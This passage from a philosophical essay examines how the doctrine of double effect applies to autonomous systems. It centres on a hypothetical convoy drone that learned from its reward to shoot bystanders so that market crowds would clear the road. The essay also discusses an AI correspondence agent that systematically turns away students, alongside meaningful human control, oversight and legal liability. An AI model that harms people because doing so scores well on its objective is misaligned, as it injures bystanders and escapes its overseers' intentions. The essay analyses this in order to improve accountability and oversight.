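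The sceptic need not reject double effect altogether. McMahan reports that by 2009 the doctrine had probably become a minority position among moral philosophers, and that some of the papers he reviewed for a leading journal dismissed it in a footnote. But a sceptic could disagree with those philosophers about the terror bomber and still hold that no one behind the drone had an intention like his.

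### What the people at the market would lose

The main objection to the sceptic's view is that it abandons the people the doctrine is supposed to protect. If an army's human gunners guard the road past the market, they may sometimes endanger the crowd while fighting off an attack, but they may not shoot traders to frighten the others away, even if doing so would save more lives among the drivers. If the army then replaces the gunners with drones, the sceptic's view protects the traders only against excessive risk, although they have done nothing to give up the protection they had.

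The difference can affect which machine an army should buy. Suppose two drones get the same number of convoys through. One injures an average of five bystanders per 100 trips, all with stray fragments. The other injures four, all by shooting them to clear roads. If only risk matters, the second drone is better.

The sceptic can answer that an officer who buys the second drone for its success with convoys, knowing how it works, fails the intention condition himself, like the commander who sent the convoy drone out again. The traders would therefore lose their protection only while nobody knows what the drone is doing. Even then, the army can still have a duty to find out, and the sceptic can call it negligent if it doesn't.

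This answer makes the sceptic's position much more attractive, but negligence may not be the right name for everything that remains. In *Double Effect and Double Intention*, Zohar cites the philosopher Iris Marion Young's account of how one group can oppress another because of the way society is organised, without the dominant group's members necessarily intending it. Most people would not call such oppression an accident, even if no individual planned it. Being shot because one's injury is useful might likewise be worse than an accident, whoever failed to run the tests.

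Whether it is worse depends partly on what victims of intended harm can complain about. Quinn thinks people's rights protect them more strongly against intended harm than against side effects. Kamm denies that a terror bomber's victims have a right that he act for a better reason, since his reason doesn't change what happens to them. If she is right, the people at the market lose nothing when the doctrine does not apply.

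McMahan answers Kamm with an example. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. A bystander could shoot the enemy, but the gun's recoil would break several of the bystander's bones, so he is not required to intervene. The bystander wants the innocent man's organs to go to several patients who need transplants, and he fears that the murderer will damage them. He therefore shoots the innocent man in the head himself, and the recoil breaks his bones anyway. The victim would have died at the same time if the bystander had done nothing. Most of us still think that the bystander violates the victim's right not to be killed, although the victim is no worse off. So a fact about what an agent does can matter to the victim's rights even if it does not affect how the victim fares.

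That is a serious difficulty for Kamm's argument, but it is not enough to show that the people at the market have a special complaint. The bystander is a person who decides to kill, whereas the complaint at the market would rest on a fact about the drone. If the drone is not an agent of the right kind, we cannot assume that its reasons matter in the way a person's do.

The trolley problem can be used to test whether intentions matter. Suppose the side track loops back to the main one, so that a diverted trolley would kill the five people from the other direction unless hitting and killing one man on the loop stopped it. Thomson thinks it is permissible to divert the trolley, because an extra piece of track cannot make a major moral difference. McMahan thinks diverting it is hardly different from pushing a man in front of it, because the man's body is needed to stop it.

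A railway could install automatic switches that predict how many people will die on each route and choose the route with fewer deaths. On an ordinary side track, the switch saves five people and kills one as a side effect. On a loop, hitting the one is the means of saving the five. The switch makes the same comparison in both cases, and the managers may never have noticed that some of their tracks loop. If Thomson is right, the sceptic has overlooked nothing. But if McMahan is right, the railway has installed a machine that does what no signalman may do, and it seems inadequate to fault the managers only for not checking whether any tracks loop.

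People who share McMahan's view therefore have a reason to want a rule that applies before anyone has learned to rely on the harm and forbids installing such a switch or releasing such a drone, but Mangan's four conditions include no such rule.

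## How could the doctrine be revised for delegated systems?

A machine without intentions can neither meet nor fail the intention condition, and all the people behind the market incident meet it. Someone who finds this unsatisfactory can add a duty to double effect or replace the intention condition with a different test. Philosophers and lawyers have suggested several ways to do this, though most were addressing other problems.

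### Walzer's second intention

Walzer's 1977 revision keeps the whole doctrine and adds a second intention. People who foresee that they will harm others must also intend to reduce the harm, even if that means taking an extra risk or giving up some benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that people who regret causing harm will usually try to minimise it, and suggests making this an explicit condition. A drone doesn't feel regret, so people would have to take the precautions for it.

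The engineers would have to do this before releasing the drone, and the commander before each mission. If the engineers had subtracted more than 0.2 whenever the drone hurt bystanders, it would have held its fire at the market, and roughly 60 convoys in 100 would have arrived instead of 90. The commander might avoid some of that loss by sending soldiers ahead on foot to ask people to clear the road, but this would expose the soldiers to gunmen. Walzer would want him to seriously consider sending them, at least if the trucks were carrying something important.

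It is harder to say what an engineer should sacrifice. An engineer who adds a penalty for injuries takes no risk herself, unlike a soldier who walks into a market to warn people, and most of the added risk falls on the truck drivers. Her firm's nearest equivalent to the soldier's sacrifice might be to spend more money on testing, or to sell a drone that gets fewer convoys through than a competitor's.

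An investigator could look at what people foresaw, what alternatives they had and how burdensome each would have been, without having to know what the drone intended. Most of this evidence should be in test plans and emails. But the engineers did not foresee the shooting, so a duty to reduce *foreseen* harm would not have applied to it. We would have to extend the duty to risks they should have foreseen. They would then have failed that duty by never testing the drone near a crowd.

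With this extension, whether well-meaning people meet the revised doctrine depends on whether they take enough care. The extension keeps everything in the original doctrine, but it does not explain why shooting people to clear a road is worse than hitting them with stray fragments. Suppose the drone learned to clear the road by wounding one person instead of three. It would do less harm but still use somebody as a means, and Walzer's first intention would still be missing because no human planned the injury.

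### Meaningful human control

Many governments and campaigners have called for "meaningful human control" over the use of force by autonomous weapons without a detailed theory of what that means. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its answer on a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that a person is responsible for an action only if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone whose phobia keeps him from going outside to help an injured neighbour, although he knows he should, fails to respond to a reason. The paper applies the theory to processes that include machines and derives two conditions for meaningful human control.

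The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts. A system responds to a reason if changing the reason would change its behavior. One example of a system that fails is a program that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that people may justifiably blame her, or react to her in other ways, because of its effects. If programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commander's responsibility, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the weapon, nobody meets the condition.

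The convoy drone does not meet the tracking condition. The commander had a strong reason not to hurt people at the market, but the drone would have fired even if he had not cared about them. Like the program that detected snow, it responded to the wrong feature, in this case whether a crowd would scatter. It is less clear whether the drone meets the tracing condition. An engineer could have discovered this behavior in a simulator, so perhaps she was in a position to understand it. But if nobody would have thought to run such a test, the army should not have sent the drone out.

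These conditions apply before a system is in use, and they do not require anyone to approve each attack. Checking them takes evidence about people as well as machines. Engineers can change the facts in a simulator and see whether the drone changes its behaviour. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which cites interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, suggests interviewing the people who work with a system, for example about when they believe a human has to approve an action. If their answers are inconsistent, they don't share an understanding of who is responsible for what.

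Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. They accept that the weapon is under meaningful human control, because it does what he wants, but they regard such control as necessary rather than sufficient for an acceptable system. This makes their theory of meaningful human control a useful supplement to double effect. When a weapon tracks a commander's reasons, the harm it does is part of his plan, and we can assess his intention as we would a bomber's.

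Under the theory, people are at fault for releasing a weapon that tracks nobody's reasons, so even people with good intentions can fail the test. The test may also be hard to meet. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) warns that tracing becomes difficult when several people and subsystems contribute to an outcome. The theory also drops the doctrine's separate judgement on using people as a means. An uncontrolled drone that sprayed fragments over the market would fail for the same reason as one that shot people to clear the road.

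### Near and distant reasons

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons are relevant. To help designers decide, *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) orders reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to steer right is proximal (near), her plan to get home safely is more distal (distant), and traffic laws and social norms are more distal still.

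They use this scale to analyse a 2016 accident in which a driver died because his Tesla, driving itself, failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The car responded well to his proximal reasons, since it would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, but badly to his plan to arrive alive. Its makers could have designed it to slow down and stop in the emergency lane when he ignored its warnings to take the wheel, but they had not. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more meaningful control.

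They also offer a simple illustrative rule, that a system should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their stories, a tired man tries to drive past a crash, but his car pulls over, disables the pedals and tells him to help, because the legal duty to rescue people is more distal than his plan to go home. Under the same rule, a convoy drone would hold its fire at the market, because the law protecting civilians is more distal than the commander's plan for the convoy.

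But a distal reason, such as a plan or policy, can be worse than an operator's immediate one. The Israeli pilots in Zohar's anecdotes departed from the mission plan and held back their bombs because of what they saw at the last moment. A drone that always gave priority to distal reasons would have carried out the plan. If a government adopted a policy of terror, such a drone would follow that policy over a reluctant operator. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio allow for other rules, and say that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a system should track.

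Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action, and not just whatever motivates people. This would deal with the policy of terror, but some moral theories hold that everyone has the same reason to prevent a bad outcome. If they are right, we can't identify whose reason a drone is tracking, so knowing that it tracks this reason does not help us decide who is responsible.

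Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, reply that a person's role gives her reasons of her own. They imagine the head of a research group who uses an AI agent to manage her correspondence. The agent has a good reason each time it declines a meeting, but over a week it turns away mostly students, whom she has a particular duty to supervise. Nobody checking the decisions one at a time would notice this. Baum and colleagues propose that beforehand she write down her purposes, limits and commitments, and when the agent must consult her. Afterwards she should inspect the pattern of its decisions and revise what she wrote.

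For the convoy drone, this would require the commander to write down his duty to protect civilians and the engineers to make the drone respond to it. The commander would also review the drone's behavior over many trips, which might reveal that convoys arrived more often after shootings. Baum and colleagues hold that a person in his position must answer for what the system does even if he was not at fault, because he could have taken precautions earlier. He would owe the people at the market an explanation, though he might not deserve blame. Baum and colleagues admit that their reply to Veluwenkamp works only where someone's role gives them the relevant reasons.

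### Quinn's test without an intention

Walzer's duty and meaningful human control both concern what people do before a machine causes harm. Another way to revise double effect is to look at what the machine does to its victims. Quinn defines direct agency as harming people by deliberately involving them in something that serves one's purpose. We can adapt this definition so that nobody needs to have a purpose. Under the adapted definition, a system harms someone directly if it selects an action because of what the action will make that person do or undergo, and this harms the person.

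At the market, the drone selected its shots because wounding a few people would make the others run, so it harmed the wounded directly. When it fired at gunmen and fragments hit the same people, their involvement did not help explain its choice, so the harm was indirect. The test distinguishes the two incidents without first settling whether the drone has intentions. The test also applies to the automatic railway switch, which harms the man directly on a loop but not on an ordinary side track.

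Designers would have to apply the test by experimenting on a system's behaviour before releasing it, and armies would have to do the same before buying it. The test avoids both halves of the dilemma because a system could fail even if nobody had a bad plan, and could pass by never selecting harm of this kind.

Now suppose the noise of the gun is enough to clear the road. The drone fires into the crowd and everyone runs from the sound, but the bullets also wound a few people, which does nothing to help the convoy. Under Mangan's version of double effect, their wounds are a side effect. Quinn's test is harder to apply. If a woman breaks her ankle while running away, the drone harms her directly, because her running both helped the convoy and injured her. But if a bullet hits a man before he can move, the answer depends on how we describe his involvement. The harm is indirect if we describe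 it as hearing a loud noise, which didn't hurt him, but direct if we describe it as being fired at, which did.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, identify this problem in Quinn's original test. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library without Sam nearby, so he lies to Sam about some music at a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way there. Jack involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and so contributed to his death. Quinn's test therefore seems to count this as harmful direct agency, although Jack only wanted Sam out of the library. We might require the harm to come from exactly the feature of Sam's involvement that was useful to Jack. This clears Jack, because Sam's absence from the library was useful to him and the drive to the coffeehouse was incidental. But it may also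 clear the terror bomber, who needs the children only to seem dead. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still faces the problem of closeness, which he wanted to avoid.

Engineers can make some progress on the noise case by giving the drone a siren as loud as its gun, with no penalty for using it. If noise clears the road, a drone that has learned what the siren does will use it, because the expected reward is 0.9 with the siren and only 0.8 with the gun. Fitting a siren would therefore also be an easy remedy in the noise case. In the original incident, the crowd ran because people were hurt, so the siren would leave the expected reward at 0.6 and the drone would still fire. The experiment would show whether the drone had to hurt someone to clear the road, but not how to describe the involvement of the man with the bullet wound.

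The test needs a limit on what counts as wrongful involvement. Without one, it could condemn an automatic traffic light that makes drivers wait so that an ambulance can pass, because their waiting is useful and may harm them slightly. McMahan raises a similar problem for Quinn, using the example of summoning someone for jury duty. Quinn's doctrine avoids both problems because it covers only acts that would violate a right even without the intention, but this restriction also excludes some conduct that seems bad. McMahan imagines a passer-by who could save an accident victim at some risk to herself. The risk doesn't deter her, but she leaves him to die because he carries a donor card and her friends need organs. If he has no right to her help, Quinn's doctrine does not condemn her. Similarly, a rescue drone might learn to fly past injured climbers who carry donor cards because its designers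 rewarded it for every life saved, including those of transplant patients. If the climbers have no right to be rescued, the restricted test would not condemn this either.

Another difficulty is that the traditional doctrine is about foreseen harms, but Quinn's wording, as Fischer and colleagues point out, does not require the agent to foresee the harm. This omission means Quinn's version could apply to a drone even though nobody foresaw what it would do. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect*, Nelkin and Rickless (2014) build on Quinn's distinction but restrict their version to cases in which the agent foresees the harm. Their version would not apply to the market incident unless the drone's own predictions counted as foresight.

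Adapting the test also gives up Quinn's explanation of why direct agency is worse, since nobody behind the drone presumed that the victims were available for use. Reibetanz (1998), in *A problem for the doctrine of double effect*, argues that Quinn's explanation fails even for human agents, because it implies that a permissible act is wrong when someone does it for the same objectionable reasons. A defender of the adapted test could say instead that people have a claim against any arrangement that hurts them because hurting them is useful. This fits the view that the traders at the market should not lose their protection when drones replace gunners. But double effect makes a different claim, and someone who thinks that only a being with a will can wrong people will reject this one.

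### Standards that ignore intention

Lawyers often use objective standards, such as reasonable care, for people whose intentions nobody can discover and for organisations that may have none. These standards measure conduct without considering state of mind. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose applying them to the people who design, use or host AI programs, which they describe as agents that lack intentions but create risks.

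Ayres and Balkin explain well why the law sometimes considers a person's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the United States Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a person accused of making threats online had a culpable state of mind. Without this protection, people might be afraid to say things that the law permits. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason does not apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. They add that nobody should be able to reduce their duty of care by using a program in place of a human agent.

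Ayres and Balkin give different duties to different people. Those who use a program are responsible for the risks of using it, much as an employer is responsible for what employees do. Designers are like the makers of a defective product, whom courts judge by comparing a design's risks with its benefits. Those who host a program for others must make it reasonably safe for ordinary use. When a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, for example, Ayres and Balkin would ask whether its designers chose the training data carefully, tested the model and filtered out harmful statements, rather than whether the model was malicious.

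The convoy drone's engineers would probably fail this standard, since a penalty for injuries would have been easy to add and the danger was serious. The commander would fail it if a reasonable officer would have kept an armed drone away from a crowded market. A court would need evidence about risks, precautions and what is normal in the industry, but not about anyone's plans. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on American negligence law, would reject the developers' likely defence that they could not have foreseen a harm because it came about in a new or obscure way. The article argues that this defence puts the responsibility in the wrong place. On that view, never having imagined a drone clearing a road by wounding people would not help the engineers if they could foresee that a drone with a gun might shoot bystanders.

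Objective standards have no intention condition, so they avoid both halves of the dilemma, but they also remove the distinction between means and side effects that double effect exists to draw. Ayres and Balkin would also have the law presume, where necessary, that programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what they do. The law would then treat a drone that bombed a munitions plant as intending to kill the children next door, just like a drone that bombed the school to frighten their parents. This may be a sensible way to compensate victims. A court could treat being used as an additional harm, but it would then need something like Quinn's test to tell when a victim had been used.

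Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, would keep more of the distinction. They cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in their goals and developed strategies nobody gave them, and they propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. A court using these factors might treat the market shooting as intentional and the injuries from fragments as accidental. Like Ayres and Balkin, they do not think this requires making AI systems legal persons.

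Holding people responsible also requires finding them. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes Shruti Rajagopalan, who notes that companies, Hindu idols and other non-human legal persons have always acted through human officeholders whom the law can question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can now transact and publish, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible. An army should know who launched its drones, so this problem is less serious for the convoy drone than for a program released anonymously online.

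O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents be designed to obey the law themselves. This might have prevented the shooting, whereas liability mainly gives people a reason to prevent it. But the war crime of attacking civilians depends on intention, so to build a drone that refused to commit it, engineers would need a definition of intention that applies to the drone. Ayres and Balkin had hoped to do without such a definition, but one like that of Ward and colleagues might work.

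### A rule for people who learn how the system works

We could treat everyone behind a delegated system as a possible cooperator, in the sense Catholic theologians use, and require them to stop using the system once they learn that it achieves its goal by causing harm. This requirement would apply above all to the deployer, because he decides whether to keep using the system. It would also apply to engineers who maintain it and to operators who can refuse to launch it.

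Nobody would have broken this rule in the original market incident, since nobody knew how the drone cleared roads. The commander who read the report and sent the drone out again because of its better record would break it. So would the army that kept buying whichever drone got the most convoys through, if the people in charge had read the tests. The rule requires fairly ordinary evidence about who received which report, when they read it, and what they did next.

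This is stricter than the theologians' rule, which sometimes permits material cooperation. Suppose a commander knows about the drone's tendency but has no other way to protect a shipment of vaccines from gunmen. He hopes the market will be empty and does not want the drone to fire at anyone there. His position seems similar to that of McMahan's commander, who sends the competent pilot.

There are two reasons to be stricter with the drone than with the pilot. One is that the drone, unlike the pilot, cannot answer for its own intentions. The other is that engineers may be able to retrain the drone or lock its gun near markets, whereas a commander can do little to change a pilot's motives overnight. If engineers can make such changes, a commander who sends the drone out without them has a poor excuse. If they can't, and hospital patients will die without the vaccines, an absolute ban on the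 mission seems too strict. The rule should also allow him to use the drone on a desert road with no crowds to shoot at, because its success there would not depend on hurting anyone.

The rule does not depend on calling the commander a cooperator in wrongdoing. A critic could fairly object to that label, because people can cooperate in wrongdoing only if somebody does wrong, and a drone without duties does not. But anyone who keeps a drone because wounding people makes it succeed already fails the ordinary intention condition. This proposal therefore gives up less of the original doctrine than objective standards or the adapted version of Quinn's test, and mainly specifies when people must reconsider their plans. However, people can fail the condition only once they know what the system does, so the rule does not protect the first people the drone shoots.

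It might even encourage commanders not to read reports. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a duty that would help. Someone who relies on a system must first check whether it will allow him to do what he ought to do, as a pilot should check an aircraft's collision-avoidance system before depending on it. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. A commander with this duty could not excuse himself by leaving the report unread, and the engineers would have to give him a way to find out how the drone behaved near crowds.

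People rarely learn how a system works all at once. Suppose engineers thought there was a 1 in 50 chance that their drone had learned to shoot crowds off roads. If it had, it would fire at 90 per cent of roadside crowds, and if it hadn't, a fault would make it fire at 1 per cent. After a single shooting, the chance that it had learned to do this would be

(0.02 × 0.9) ÷ (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01),

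or about 65 per cent. That is not knowledge, but it is a strong reason to ground the drone while someone tests it. A rule that applied only to people who were certain would let an army keep flying it for as long as the investigation took.

The duty to stop a system should also go to someone able to stop it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* argues that if people lack the authority, information, tools or time to intervene, holding them responsible punishes them for being nearby and prevents nothing. An organisation should move the responsibility to whoever has that control. The convoy drone's operator may have had a few seconds to act and no power to ground the other drones. An officer who can ground the whole fleet should therefore receive the report on the market incident and decide whether any drones fly the next day.
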